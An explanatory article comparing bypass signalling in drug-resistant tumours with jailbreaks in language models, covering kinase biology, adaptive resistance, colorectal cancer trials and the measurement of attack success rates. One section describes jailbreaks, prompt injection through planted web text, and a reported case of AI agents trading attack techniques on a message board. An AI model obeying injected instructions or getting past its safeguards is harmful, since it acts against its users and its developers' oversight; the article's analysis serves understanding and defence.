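# Bypass loops in drug-resistant tumours and the patching of jailbreaks in language models

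## What are a bypass loop in a tumour and a jailbreak in a language model?

A bypass loop is one way a tumour survives a drug. The drug blocks a signal that was making the cancer cells grow, and the cells start growing again in response to a different signal, sometimes one they produce themselves. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) to produce output that its developer meant it to refuse. In both cases, someone has blocked one route to an unwanted result, and the result comes about by another. How much more the two cases have in common depends on how each works.

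### How a growth signal travels

Cells divide in response to signals. Many of these signals are ligands, molecules that bind to a matching receptor on the cell surface and switch it on. Many of these receptors are also kinases, enzymes that pass signals by attaching phosphate groups to proteins. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Receptor tyrosine kinases*, count 58 of them in humans, in 20 families. Those that come up most often in research on drug resistance include EGFR, MET and the FGFR family, whose ligands are the fibroblast growth factors (FGFs).

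Each receptor has an outer part that binds the ligand, a short stretch that crosses the cell membrane, and an inner part that contains the kinase. At rest, the inner part is folded so that it blocks its own active site. When a ligand binds outside, two receptors usually pair up, and each attaches phosphate groups to the other's inner part. These phosphates unblock the active site and give other signalling proteins a place to dock. The MAPK pathway is one of the signalling chains that start there. RAS, RAF, MEK and ERK activate one another in that order and carry the signal to the nucleus, where it changes which genes are active.

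*Deciphering molecular pathways in urological cancers* names PI3K/AKT/mTOR and JAK/STAT as main growth pathways alongside MAPK. EGFR feeds the MAPK and PI3K pathways, the receptor ALK feeds all three, and BRAF, one of the RAF proteins, feeds only MAPK. So dozens of receptors feed a handful of shared pathways, and this overlap makes a bypass possible.

In many tumours, a mutation, extra gene copies or a rearranged gene keeps one of these kinases active when it should be off, and the tumour comes to depend on it. Kinase inhibitors are drugs that block such kinases, many by sitting in the pocket where the kinase would otherwise bind ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate. *Emerging Insights into Targeted Therapy-Tolerant Persister Cells in Cancer* (Cabanos and Hata, 2021) reports that drugs against EGFR and ALK in lung cancer and against BRAF in melanoma often shrink tumours dramatically,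 until resistance ends the response.

Resistance can come from a change in the drug's target. The T790M mutation, for instance, alters the pocket in EGFR so that the earlier EGFR drugs bind poorly. In a bypass, the drug still blocks its target, but the growth signal no longer depends on that target. Cabanos and Hata report that MET activation accounts for 5–10% of lung cancer resistance to EGFR inhibitors. In experimental models, MET switches both the PI3K and MAPK pathways back on while EGFR stays blocked.

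A bypass may not require a new mutation. *Registered report* summarises an experiment in which Wilson and colleagues used sunitinib, a kinase inhibitor, to treat cells from a soft-tissue cancer with extra copies of the gene for one receptor, PDGFR. Adding FGF to the dish reactivated ERK and made the cells resistant. The cells already had a second receptor on their surface, and FGF was the ligand it lacked. A suitable second inhibitor could overcome this kind of resistance.

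### Where the ligand comes from

A researcher supplied the ligand in that experiment, but in a tumour it has to come from cells. In an autocrine loop, a cell releases a ligand that activates its own receptors. If neighbouring cells supply the ligand, the signal is paracrine. *Functional roles of fibroblast growth factor receptors (FGFRs) signaling in human cancers* gives examples of both. Silencing either the receptor FGFR1 or its ligand FGF2 stopped the growth of human melanomas in laboratory animals, which is consistent with an autocrine loop. In the prostate, connective tissue produces FGF10, which acts on the epithelial cells next to it.

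The drug can also strengthen the loop. As *Tolerant/Persister Cancer Cells and the Path to Resistance to Targeted Therapy* recounts, inhibiting the MAPK pathway in several kinds of cancer cell raised their secretion of FGF and of interleukin-6, another signalling molecule. Both then acted on the cells' own receptors and activated the STAT3 pathway, which helped the cells survive. Drugs that interrupted the loop could prevent resistance and promote tumour regression. (Feedback relief, the loss of a pathway's own brakes when a drug lowers its activity, is a related way in which treatment can raise other signals.)

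Saying that a tumour found another route can mean different things, depending on where the ligand comes from. In an autocrine loop, the cancer cell makes both the ligand and its receptor, whereas in a paracrine loop the ligand may come from healthy tissue.

### What a developer blocks in a language model

A language model computes its output from the text it receives, using a very large set of numbers called weights. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Fine-tuning then adjusts them further, using example answers and human ratings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), separates this training stage from the deployment stage, when people use the model. In ordinary deployment, conversations do not change the weights. Only the text varies, which includes the developer's standing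 instructions, the user's messages, and any documents or web pages that a program feeds in. A developer can still retrain the model and release a new version, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can alter them.

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests. It does not necessarily remove the model's ability to fulfil those requests, which is why NIST describes attackers as trying to "recover or re-enable" capabilities that later training was meant to curb. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they create attacks and train the model to refuse them.

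Filters are separate programs or models that check what goes into or comes out of a language model and block what they flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they require extra computation and some attacks get past them. Because every safeguard has gaps, it recommends using several layers, for example a safety-trained model with filters on both its input and its output.

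A jailbreak comes from the model's own user and gets past one or more of these layers. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material the model will read, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's intent. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and keeps "direct" for a user who tries to override the developer's instructions.) Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, as text, and nothing reliably marks which is which.

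When developers learn of an attack, they usually patch the system by changing its training, instructions or filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a "cat and mouse" game, in which developers need specific examples of failure to train against and attackers keep producing new ones. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The *AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published in August 2026, covers widely accessible jailbreaks aimed at weapons development and offensive hacking. Some deployed systems resisted every family of jailbreak tested, while others had numerous vulnerabilities.

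### What an attack success rate measures

Most evidence about jailbreaks comes as an attack success rate, and the name suggests something simpler than what researchers compute. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the figure usually gives the share of goals achieved (a goal being one forbidden request) and not the share of attempts that worked. How many attempts each goal receives then matters a great deal. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

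1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each answer independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, counting the best of 392 answers per request, against 31% for a rival method that got one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

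They also tried plain repetition. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, after putting 160 requests to it once each with no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of the same requests, also with no jailbreak but with the randomness turned up, and counted a request as a success if any of its 50 answers succeeded. The rate was 0.83. The gap is approximate because the two teams' judges, the people or programs that decide whether an answer counts as a success, were not identical. Judge errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. In one worked example, two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5, but a judge that is 80% accurate on both scores them at 0.46 and 0.60.

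The figures are still useful, but two defences may be equally strong even if one study reports a rate of 90% and another reports 30%.

### The two cases side by side

| | Tumour treated with a kinase inhibitor | Deployed language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender blocks | One kinase, and the growth signal that runs through it | One known way of obtaining forbidden output |
| What other route exists | Other receptors that feed the same signalling chains | Other inputs that lead to the same output |
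| What finds it | Differences among cells and drug-induced changes within them, sorted by selection for growth | Users, researchers and automated attack programs |
| How a successful route spreads | Resistant cells divide; released ligands can act on neighbours | People copy and publish working inputs, some of which work on several models |
| What the defender can change | The drug, the dose and the combination of drugs | The weights (by retraining), the instructions, the filters and who has access |

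The table simplifies several of these entries. Spread in a tumour depends on more than descent. *Tolerant/Persister Cancer Cells and the Path to Resistance to Targeted Therapy* describes experiments in mixed tumours where treating drug-sensitive cells enhanced the growth of resistant ones. On the model side, "users" includes everyone from amateurs to professional testers. NIST also describes set-ups in which one model writes attacks on a second and a third judges the results, with no human refining the attempts. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) observes that bloggers keep public lists of working jailbreaks. A jailbreak that one person finds is therefore soon available to many.

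### Two claims in one comparison

Someone who likens jailbreaks to drug resistance may be making either of two claims. The first is that closing one route leaves others open, because many paths lead to the same result and the defence acts on only one of them. This holds regardless of who or what searches for the other paths. Williams-King and colleagues make this claim about language models, writing that patches target a specific attack mechanism while many similar ones might remain. For tumours, *FGFR Aberrations in Solid Tumors* reports that when a drug blocks FGFR, cells often rely on other receptors instead, including EGFR and MET, partly through a greater supply of ligands. In lung cancer the reverse can happen, with cells turning to FGFR when EGFR is blocked, so a receptor that drives one tumour can be the bypass in another.

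The other claim is that the blocked system itself searches for the open routes. "Search" is a figure of speech for tumours, since cells don't plan, but it describes something researchers can observe. Cabanos and Hata recount an experiment in which their group divided lung cancer cells into many small pools and treated them with an EGFR inhibitor until resistance appeared. In 5–10% of the pools, resistance appeared quickly, in as little as two weeks. DNA barcodes, which let researchers trace each cell's descendants, showed that these resistant cells came from rare cells that already carried the T790M mutation before treatment. In most pools, nearly all the cells died, a few drug-tolerant survivors grew slowly, and full resistance took up to a year. Cultures grown from single cells without the mutation also eventually developed T790M or other resistance mechanisms. So some resistance mechanisms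 were present before treatment and others arose during it. In both cases, the treated population produced them and the drug determined which ones multiplied.

No published work appears to compare kinase-inhibitor resistance with jailbreaks, so this comparison draws on two separate literatures. The most similar work uses analogies from other fields. Williams-King and colleagues draw on the arms races of computer security. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) draws lessons from immune systems but warns that such analogies have inherent limits. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) comes closest. It likens populations of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) to bacteria that pass resistance genes to one another, but notes that agents, unlike bacteria, can reason about the future.

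*Interactive Alignment* helps assess the claim about search by setting out what an evolutionary account needs. Agents must interact in ways that affect others, the instructions that govern them must change, and success must let an agent spread its changed instructions. When a chatbot with fixed weights refuses a request and the conversation ends, it does not obviously meet the last two conditions. The people trying to jailbreak it come much closer, since they vary their inputs, keep what works and pass it on. AI agents are a harder case. *Interactive Alignment* cites reports of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents traded techniques through a message board. The reports do not suggest that the agents fully copied themselves, but methods and goals did pass between them as text.

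The two claims also require different defences. If only the claim about routes holds, a developer faces human opponents, and can watch for them, close their accounts or make the search too difficult to be worthwhile. If the claim about search also holds, the pressure to get around a block comes from inside the system and would continue without an attacker.

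## How does a tumour cell restart growth after its main signal is blocked?

A tumour cell can recover its growth signal within hours of exposure to a drug, before a new mutation could spread through the tumour. This is called adaptive resistance. It develops within hours to weeks through changes in signalling or gene activity, without a new mutation. Growth pathways are prone to it because, when active, they switch on their own restraints. A drug that slows the pathway also weakens these restraints, so the signals they suppressed can return.

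### How a pathway loses its brakes

Most of these restraints depend on ERK, the last kinase in the MAPK pathway. Active ERK feeds back on the proteins that activated it. *Negative feedback regulation of the ERK1/2 MAPK pathway* (Lake, Corrêa and Müller, 2016) sorts these effects by speed. Some are nearly instantaneous because ERK attaches phosphate groups to existing proteins. Others take longer because ERK has to switch on genes and the cell then has to make the inhibitor proteins they encode.

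The fast brakes act at almost every step between the receptor and ERK. ERK adds a phosphate to EGFR that makes it harder for one receptor to activate its partner. ERK also activates CDC25C, an enzyme that removes a phosphate EGFR needs to signal. One step further down, ERK modifies SOS1, the protein that switches RAS on, so that it detaches from the adaptor proteins that link it to the receptor. ERK also modifies CRAF, a close relative of BRAF, so that it cannot reach the cell membrane or bind to active RAS. CRAF then does not respond even when a different growth factor has already activated RAS, so a brake at this level holds back signals from many receptors at once.

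The slow brakes include the Sprouty proteins, which stop receptors from activating RAS, and the DUSPs, which remove phosphates from ERK itself.

Lake and colleagues describe an experiment that removed a single brake on FGFR1 by altering the receptor so that ERK could no longer attach a phosphate at one position. FGF then kept the receptor active for longer, and cells with the altered receptor divided and migrated more. Some of the phosphates that ERK attaches to receptors do more than act as brakes. The one on EGFR also slows the receptor's removal from the cell surface, which would tend to prolong its signal.

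The BRAF V600E mutation changes one amino acid in BRAF and leaves the kinase permanently active, whether or not RAS is on. In a cancer cell with this mutation, ERK activity is high, so negative feedback is strong and the surface receptors contribute little to the signal. A RAF inhibitor such as vemurafenib blocks the mutant BRAF, and ERK activity falls. Other enzymes remove the phosphates that ERK had attached, and the Sprouty proteins break down without ERK to drive their replacement. Any receptor that is already active, or has a ligand available, can then switch RAS on. RAS activates CRAF. It also promotes pairing between BRAF and CRAF, and the drug bound to one partner helps activate the other, an effect called paradoxical activation. Either route carries the signal to MEK and then ERK while the drug is still bound to its target.

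This is feedback relief. The recovery is usually partial, presumably because returning ERK activity rebuilds some of the brakes.

### The same mutation in melanoma and colon cancer

How far the signal recovers depends heavily on the type of cell. *EGFR-mediated re-activation of MAPK signaling contributes to insensitivity* (Corcoran, Ebi and colleagues, 2012) reports that RAF inhibitors had produced responses in about 60–80% of patients with BRAF-mutant melanoma. In BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer, vemurafenib produced just one partial response among 19 patients, or about 5%. Both cancers had the same mutation, so something else in the cell had to explain the difference.

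Two groups traced the renewed growth to EGFR in early 2012. In *Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR*, Prahallad and colleagues (2012) searched for the kinase responsible without assuming which one it was. They used RNA interference, a technique that lowers the production of one chosen protein, to knock down a different kinase in each of many cells. They then treated the cells with vemurafenib and looked for knockdowns that became rare. Cells with less EGFR became rare only when the drug was present, suggesting that EGFR helped cells withstand it.

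Drugs against EGFR gave the same result. In several BRAF-mutant colon cancers, combining vemurafenib with gefitinib, erlotinib or the antibody cetuximab worked far better than either drug alone, both in cell culture and in living animals. Prahallad and colleagues also added EGFR to melanoma cells, which have little of it, and the cells became resistant to vemurafenib. Together, these experiments are unusually good evidence that EGFR causes the resistance, because resistance fell when EGFR was blocked and appeared when it was added.

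Corcoran and colleagues treated melanoma and colorectal cell lines with vemurafenib and measured phosphorylated ERK, the active form. It fell in both types of cell and stayed low in the melanoma lines. In the colorectal lines, it began to recover after as little as three to six hours and was back to about 25–50% of its initial level by 24 hours. The colorectal cells also had far more active RAS after treatment, so the returning signal was coming from upstream of BRAF.

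They next measured which receptors were active. The melanoma cells had almost no active receptors, with or without the drug. The colorectal cells had high levels of several, including EGFR, HER2, MET and IGF1R, any of which might have let the cells bypass the drug. Blocking MET or IGF1R did not keep ERK activity low, even though the inhibitors worked on their targets. Blocking EGFR with gefitinib did keep it low, and so did knocking down EGFR. Vemurafenib and gefitinib together reduced cell numbers below their starting point in all but one of the colorectal lines. Vemurafenib alone had not done this in any of them. In mice, vemurafenib alone modestly slowed tumours grown from one of these lines and did not slow those grown from another. Adding erlotinib, another EGFR inhibitor, shrank most of the tumours, and trials of such combinations in patients followed.

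A signal can return without mattering much. Vemurafenib also raised the activity of AKT, a kinase in the PI3K pathway, through IGF1R. Blocking EGFR left this increase in place, yet the cells still died. Blocking IGF1R reduced the increase but helped less. These cells evidently depended more on ERK than on AKT.

The two groups disagree about what the drug does to EGFR. Prahallad and colleagues report that blocking BRAF quickly activates the receptor, which would fit the loss of a brake on EGFR itself, such as CDC25C. Corcoran and colleagues looked for such an increase at several times over 48 hours and did not find one; if anything, active EGFR declined slightly later on. They concluded that EGFR had been active before treatment but had not mattered while mutant BRAF was active, because something kept its signal from reaching RAS. They suspected Sprouty. The level of one Sprouty protein fell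 after treatment, just as the activating phosphates on CRAF and ERK appeared, though they had not yet shown that one caused the other. Different cell lines might rely on different brakes, and either explanation supports blocking EGFR as well as BRAF.

Human tumours gave some support. Active EGFR was abundant in six of ten BRAF-mutant colorectal tumours, compared with two of eleven melanomas. The sample was small. Because it describes tumours at one moment, it shows that many colorectal tumours were ready for this kind of resistance, but not that the signal returns in a patient.

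### A receptor that EGFR had kept switched off

Lung cancer cells can have almost none of the second receptor at first. In *Rapidly Acquired Resistance to EGFR Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors in NSCLC Cell Lines*, Ware, Marshall and colleagues (2010) treated such cells with gefitinib for four days and compared their gene expression with that of untreated cells. Expression of FGFR2 and FGFR3 had risen, but expression of FGFR1, FGFR4 and the FGF ligands had not. Neither had expression of MET or IGF1R, which others had already linked to gefitinib resistance.

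A drug can raise a gene's activity by acting on a protein other than its target, but Ware and colleagues found good evidence against this explanation. The receptors FGFR2 and FGFR3 rose only in cell lines where EGFR was signalling, and did not change in lines that lacked EGFR or did not respond to gefitinib. An antibody against EGFR, which works quite differently from gefitinib, had the same effect. When the group activated EGFR with its natural ligand in a line that already had plenty of FGFR2 and FGFR3, both receptors declined.

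They also found part of the mechanism. They joined the DNA that controls the FGFR2 gene to a gene for a light-producing enzyme, so that the cells glowed more brightly when the control region was active. Gefitinib increased the glow, as did drugs against MEK and SRC, two kinases that EGFR activates. Forcing either kinase to stay active weakened gefitinib's effect. Signals through these kinases had therefore been suppressing FGFR2. As in feedback relief in colon cancer, the drug removes a brake, but here the brake acts on the gene, so the cell has to make the new receptors before they can signal.

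FGFR2 gene activity peaked within 24–48 hours of adding gefitinib, and FGFR3 followed more slowly. In earlier research, extra copies of the MET gene took about six months to appear under the same drug. The two times are not quite comparable, since having more of a receptor is not yet resistance, but the FGFR2 rise was too fast to be explained by the slow spread of a rare mutant.

To test whether the new receptors worked, Ware and colleagues kept two cell lines in another EGFR inhibitor, AG1478, for three days, then added FGF2 for 15 minutes and measured ERK activity. In the line H322c, FGF2 raised ERK activity 5.0-fold in cells treated with the inhibitor and 1.5-fold in untreated cells. In H1650, it raised ERK activity 10.7-fold in treated cells but produced no rise in untreated cells (0.9-fold). Part of this difference arises because the inhibitor had already cut ERK activity to about 0.4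 of its normal level in H322c and 0.2 in H1650. If the increases are counted from those lower levels, as seems likely, FGF2 still brought ERK activity to roughly twice the untreated level in both lines. An FGFR inhibitor abolished this response.

Growth came back too. The group suspended the cells in soft agar, where most normal cells cannot multiply because they have nothing to attach to. EGFR inhibition stopped the cancer cells from forming colonies, and adding FGF2 or the related FGF7 restored them. Human fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue, could take the place of the added ligand. When H322c cells grew above a layer of fibroblasts, gefitinib no longer held them back significantly. Adding an FGFR inhibitor made gefitinib effective again, although the FGFR inhibitor did little by itself. (The fibroblasts came from human gum tissue, so the experiment shows that neighbouring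 cells can rescue a tumour cell. It does not show how often those in a lung do.)

In this study, the drug raised the levels of FGF receptors but did not change the levels of their ligands. The FGF was either added by the researchers or produced by fibroblasts, so this was a paracrine rescue rather than an autocrine loop.

### How general is rescue by a ligand?

Fibroblasts and other neighbouring cells release many ligands besides FGF. Wilson and colleagues argued in 2012 that such ligands could protect cancer cells from a wide range of kinase inhibitors. *Registered report* singles out three experiments. In the first, FGF protected soft-tissue cancer cells from sunitinib. In the second, the ligand NRG1 partly protected BRAF-mutant melanoma cells from vemurafenib by activating the receptor HER3 and then AKT. Lapatinib, which blocks EGFR and HER2, removed the protection. In the third, HGF,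 the ligand of MET, activated ERK in lung cancer cells with a mutated EGFR and made them resistant to erlotinib. The MET inhibitor crizotinib reversed this.

In each of three cancers with different drivers, a ligand could rescue the cells from the first drug, and a second drug could undo the rescue. The melanoma result was the weakest, which fits the finding in BRAF-mutant colon cells that AKT cannot fully replace ERK.

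In 2014, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, an effort to replicate prominent laboratory studies of cancer, published its plan to repeat these experiments. A contract laboratory would treat each cell line with six concentrations of the first drug, alone, with the ligand, and with both the ligand and the second drug. After 72 hours it would count the surviving cells and compare the doses needed to halve their number. The published results were images and curves, and Wilson's group was unable to share the underlying values, so the planners had to guess how much the measurements would vary before deciding how many repeats to run.

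No completed replication of Wilson's experiments appears to have been published. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* (2021) reports that the project finished its experiments for 18 of the 29 papers with published plans. Four of the other 11 yielded no results, and the rest yielded only partial ones, often because of mundane technical problems. An unfinished replication doesn't count against the original result, but it leaves that result without the planned direct check.

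By 2014 other groups had found indirect support: FGF protected cells from sunitinib, NRG1 activated AKT despite vemurafenib, and HGF protected lung cancer cells from erlotinib. In each case the same second drug reversed the effect. These groups used different cells from Wilson's, so their results make the general claim more believable but don't show whether his particular measurements would hold up. In all of these experiments the researchers also chose the ligand and the dose, so the results don't show how often such a signal reaches the cells in a tumour.

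### When resistant cells make the ligand themselves

One lung cancer line did develop a complete autocrine loop. In *Activation of the FGF2-FGFR1 Autocrine Pathway*, Terai, Soejima and colleagues (2013) exposed two gefitinib-sensitive lines, PC9 and HCC827, to the drug over a long period until resistant cells grew out. The resistant PC9 cells made more FGFR1 and FGF2 than their parent cells. FGF2 was the only FGF gene whose activity rose. The team sequenced the relevant part of EGFR and found no T790M mutation.

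Silencing FGF2, the ligand that the resistant PC9 cells produced themselves, made gefitinib work again. Silencing its receptor, FGFR1, or blocking it with a drug had the same effect. The loop was therefore helping to keep the cells resistant and was not just a by-product of months of exposure to gefitinib.

Later results are messier. Azuma, Kawahara and colleagues (2014), in *FGFR1 activation is an escape mechanism in human lung cancer cells*, found the same pair, FGFR1 and FGF2, in cells resistant to afatinib, a drug that blocks several members of the EGFR family. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Molecular mechanism of acquired drug resistance in the EGFR‐TKI resistant cell line*, grew HCC827 cells in erlotinib for about eight months. The resistant cells contained more FGF2 protein, but the FGF2 gene was not significantly more active and the receptor the group measured had not increased.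 Some of the gene copies carried a mutation that might explain the extra protein. An FGFR inhibitor restored part of the cells' sensitivity to erlotinib, but it also made erlotinib work better in the original, non-resistant cells, so the result does not clearly confirm that FGFR signalling caused the resistance.

Pemetrexed is a chemotherapy drug that stops cells from making the building blocks of DNA, and it does not target a growth receptor. When Miura, Oba and colleagues (2019), in *FGF2-FGFR1 pathway activation together with thymidylate synthase upregulation*, made PC9 cells resistant to it, the cells released around 30 times as much FGF2 and had more FGFR1. Silencing FGF2 restored some of their sensitivity. The same loop appeared in a second cell line, but silencing FGF2 there increased the activity of EGFR and ERK instead of reducing it. The FGF2–FGFR1 loop can evidently arise without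 a growth signal being blocked, and its effects differ between cells. This makes it hard to explain the loop simply as the release of a brake that EGFR had been applying.

Comparing cells before and after months of treatment cannot show how the loop arose. The drug may have caused cells to make more FGF2, or a few cells may have made more of it by chance before treatment and then outgrown the others.

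Experiments over shorter periods suggest that the cell seldom relies on a single new signal. In *Induction of Multiple Alternative Mitogenic Signaling Pathways*, Celeste and Powers (2024) treated PC9 cells with gefitinib and BRAF-mutant melanoma cells with the RAF inhibitor dabrafenib. Over nine days, signs of activity increased in at least four other growth pathways in both cell types. They also measured gene activity in individual cells and found that, after 72 hours, markers of several pathways had risen in the same cells, rather than each pathway switching on in a different group of cells.

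Those markers show that a pathway is active, not that the cell needs it. Corcoran's experience with AKT is a reason for caution. Most of the surviving cells also do not restart growth. From 100,000 PC9 cells, Celeste and Powers counted on the order of 500 small colonies after 50 days in gefitinib. They cite another group that filmed PC9 cells under an EGFR inhibitor for two weeks. More than 90% of the survivors never divided, and only about 0.5% formed colonies of six cells or more. Changed signalling is therefore widespread among survivors while regrowth is rare, and this difference needs an explanation.

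### Does the cell search for a route or fall back on one?

Feedback relief requires no search, because the second receptor or its gene, the chain it feeds and the brake that held it down are all in place before treatment. The drug releases them by blocking the main signal, as it was designed to do. If this were the only mechanism, one could predict a cell's response from its type. The colon cancer work largely fits this, since all the BRAF-mutant colorectal lines had active EGFR and the melanoma lines did not. Similarly, Ware and colleagues noticed that FGFR2 and FGFR3 also rise in healthy airway cells as these mature, so gefitinib may be setting off part of a programme that such lung cells already have.

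In April 2026, Gustavo França and Itai Yanai of New York University proposed a mechanism in which cells try out different responses. Their article was a *Nature* perspective, which argues for an idea rather than reporting a new experiment. According to NYU Langone Health, they started from the observation that tumour cells often become resistant even to drugs they have never encountered. This observation alone gives their mechanism limited support, because the feedback that restrains growth signalling can fail when ERK activity falls, whether or not the cell has encountered vemurafenib before. But it does raise the question of how a cell could adapt to a stress for which it has no ready-made response.

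The proposal centres on AP-1, a family of transcription factors, which are proteins that bind to DNA and control how active genes are. AP-1 proteins work in pairs, and the many possible pairings let the family switch on many different sets of genes. When a drug or another source of stress activates AP-1, various pairs form and change gene activity across the genome. Some of those changes happen to reduce the stress and others make it worse. França and Yanai hypothesise that pairs which reduce stress become more stable while the others are lost, so that over time the cell settles on a combination that helps it survive. Changes in how the cell packages its DNA then preserve that pattern, and daughter cells inherit it.

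França compares this to an evolutionary algorithm running inside each cell. The comparison shows how the proposal differs from selection for growth, which relies on variation among cells. In the proposal, a single cell passes through several states of gene activity, and a state can fail without the cell dying. In his talk summary for the 2026 meeting report *Challenges and advances in drug resistance and tolerance in cancer*, Yanai describes this as an exploratory mode of gene regulation.

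Several experiments show that AP-1 matters for resistance. *Integrative multi-omics identifies AP-1 transcription factor as a targetable mediator* (2025) reports that removing AP-1 proteins from lung cancer cells resistant to the EGFR inhibitor osimertinib made the drug work again. AP-1 is therefore necessary for resistance in those cells, but this could also be true if AP-1 were one part of a fixed programme.

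*AP-1 mediates cellular adaptation and memory formation* (2026) bears more directly on the proposal. Cancer cells first exposed to a low dose of a drug became able to withstand a high one, so they had changed during the exposure. They then retained patterns of gene activity that had been temporary, and this memory depended on AP-1. A two-colour reporter indicated that the memory sits at individual copies of a gene rather than in the cell as a whole. The cells retained both gene activity that the drug had induced and activity that had arisen by chance. It is not obvious why a purely pre-wired response would retain chance activity. However, this does not show that the cells kept a chance pattern because it relieved stress, which the proposal requires.

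Other work suggests that any such search would be limited. Degefu, Bujnowska and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic modeling reveals a configurable AP-1 network governing cell-state heterogeneity*, start from the observation that melanoma cells occupy only some of the possible AP-1 combinations. They modelled how AP-1 proteins pair up, compete and regulate one another, and these interactions could keep a cell out of most combinations. A study reported by the Institute for Systems Biology (ISB) in Seattle points much more to a programme than to trial and error. Melanoma cells under targeted therapy became drug-tolerant within days through a coordinated series of changes in a precise order, with no sign of random drift.

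Researchers often infer that AP-1 is active because the DNA that becomes accessible in resistant cells is rich in the short sequences that AP-1 binds. *Covariate-adjusted AP-1 motif architecture and footprinting track olaparib-adaptive chromatin remodelling*, a 2026 analysis of ovarian cancer cells, warns that this evidence is indirect. The DNA's chemical composition, the length of the accessible stretch and its initial accessibility can all affect the count of these sequences, and related proteins recognise many of the same ones.

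Pre-wired feedback is currently much better supported as an explanation of the first hours and days. Researchers have identified particular brakes, removed or restored particular receptors, and changed the outcome each time. Pre-wired feedback explains less well the loops that take months to appear, such as FGF2–FGFR1 in cells resistant to pemetrexed. For those loops, the AP-1 proposal competes with ordinary selection among cells that already differed. Distinguishing the two would require following individual cells through treatment to see whether cells in states that fail to relieve their stress switch to other states and survive, or die. França and Yanai's group plans to use gene editing and single-cell measurements to map which AP-1 pairs contribute to resistance against which drugs.

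## What happens in patients when the second route is blocked too?

By 2012, laboratory work had shown that EGFR restores the growth signal when a drug blocks BRAF in colorectal cancer, so small trials soon tried blocking both. Ahronian and Corcoran (2015), in *Effective MAPK Inhibition is critical for therapeutic responses in colorectal cancer*, compare the response rates (the share of patients whose tumours shrank by a standard amount). Adding a MEK inhibitor to a RAF inhibitor raised the rate from about 5% to 12%, and adding an EGFR inhibitor instead raised it to 13–26%. In early results, the rate with all three drugs was around 40%.

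Some of these patients had biopsies before and during treatment, so researchers could measure MAPK signalling in their tumours. Even with two drugs, signalling fell less than it did in melanoma patients who took a RAF inhibitor alone. With three drugs, it fell about as much as in those melanoma patients. These comparisons are between separate small trials, but they fit the earlier cell-line results.

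### Two trials of the same pair of drugs

Two large randomised trials then tested encorafenib, a newer BRAF inhibitor, together with cetuximab, the antibody against EGFR. *Encorafenib, binimetinib, and cetuximab in BRAF V600E–mutated colorectal cancer* (Kopetz, Grothey and colleagues, 2019) reports the first, BEACON. Its 665 patients had metastatic cancer that had progressed after one or two earlier treatments. Median survival for such patients is four to six months after their first treatment fails. One group received encorafenib and cetuximab, another received both drugs plus the MEK inhibitor binimetinib, and a control group received cetuximab with chemotherapy.

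BREAKWATER enrolled patients who had not yet had drug treatment for metastatic disease. In *Encorafenib, Cetuximab and mFOLFOX6 in BRAF-mutant Colorectal Cancer*, Elez, Yoshino and colleagues (2025) report on three groups. One received the pair with mFOLFOX6, a standard chemotherapy combination, and another received the pair alone. The third received standard care, which was chemotherapy with or without bevacizumab, an antibody that hinders the growth of blood vessels.

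The table shows the main results. The BEACON results come from the review *Targeting BRAF V600E in metastatic colorectal cancer*. The times are medians.

| Trial and treatment | Response rate | Months without progression | Months of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BEACON (previously treated)** | | | |
| Encorafenib + cetuximab | 20% | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Encorafenib + cetuximab + binimetinib | 26% | 4.3 | 9.0 |
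| Cetuximab + chemotherapy | 2% | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| **BREAKWATER (previously untreated)** | | | |
| Encorafenib + cetuximab + chemotherapy | 60.9% | 12.8 | 30.3 |
| Encorafenib + cetuximab | 45.6% | 6.8 | 19.5 |
| Standard care | 40.0% | 7.1 | 15.1 |

(The 60.9% and 40.0% come from the first 110 patients in each group. Among all patients, the rates were 65.7% and 37.4%.)

In BEACON, the MEK inhibitor added little. *Colorectal Cancer Heterogeneity and the Impact on Precision Medicine and Therapy Efficacy* reports that after six more months of follow-up, median survival was 9.3 months both with and without it, compared with 5.9 months in the control group. Severe side effects occurred in 58% of patients on three drugs and 50% of those on two. The investigators had not designed BEACON to compare the two-drug and three-drug groups, so it could have missed a small benefit. Still, *Real-World Evidence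 as a Driver of Precision Oncology* reports that guidelines now recommend the two-drug combination for previously treated patients.

BEACON doesn't isolate the benefit of blocking EGFR, because every group received cetuximab and none received encorafenib alone. The argument for blocking both proteins therefore depends on earlier trials. The RAF inhibitor vemurafenib, given without an EGFR block, had shrunk tumours in about 5% of patients. Cetuximab with chemotherapy shrank them in 2%, and encorafenib with cetuximab shrank them in 20%. The cell experiments predicted this pattern, but the 5% comes from a different trial, and encorafenib acts for longer than vemurafenib.

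Chemotherapy does not explain all of the rise in survival from 8 months to 30 in the table, because BEACON's patients had already been through at least one failed treatment and BREAKWATER's had not. Among patients who received the same two drugs without chemotherapy, on slightly different schedules, the response rate was 20% in BEACON and 45.6% in BREAKWATER, and median survival was 8.4 months and 19.5 months. Most of that gap must come from differences between the patients.

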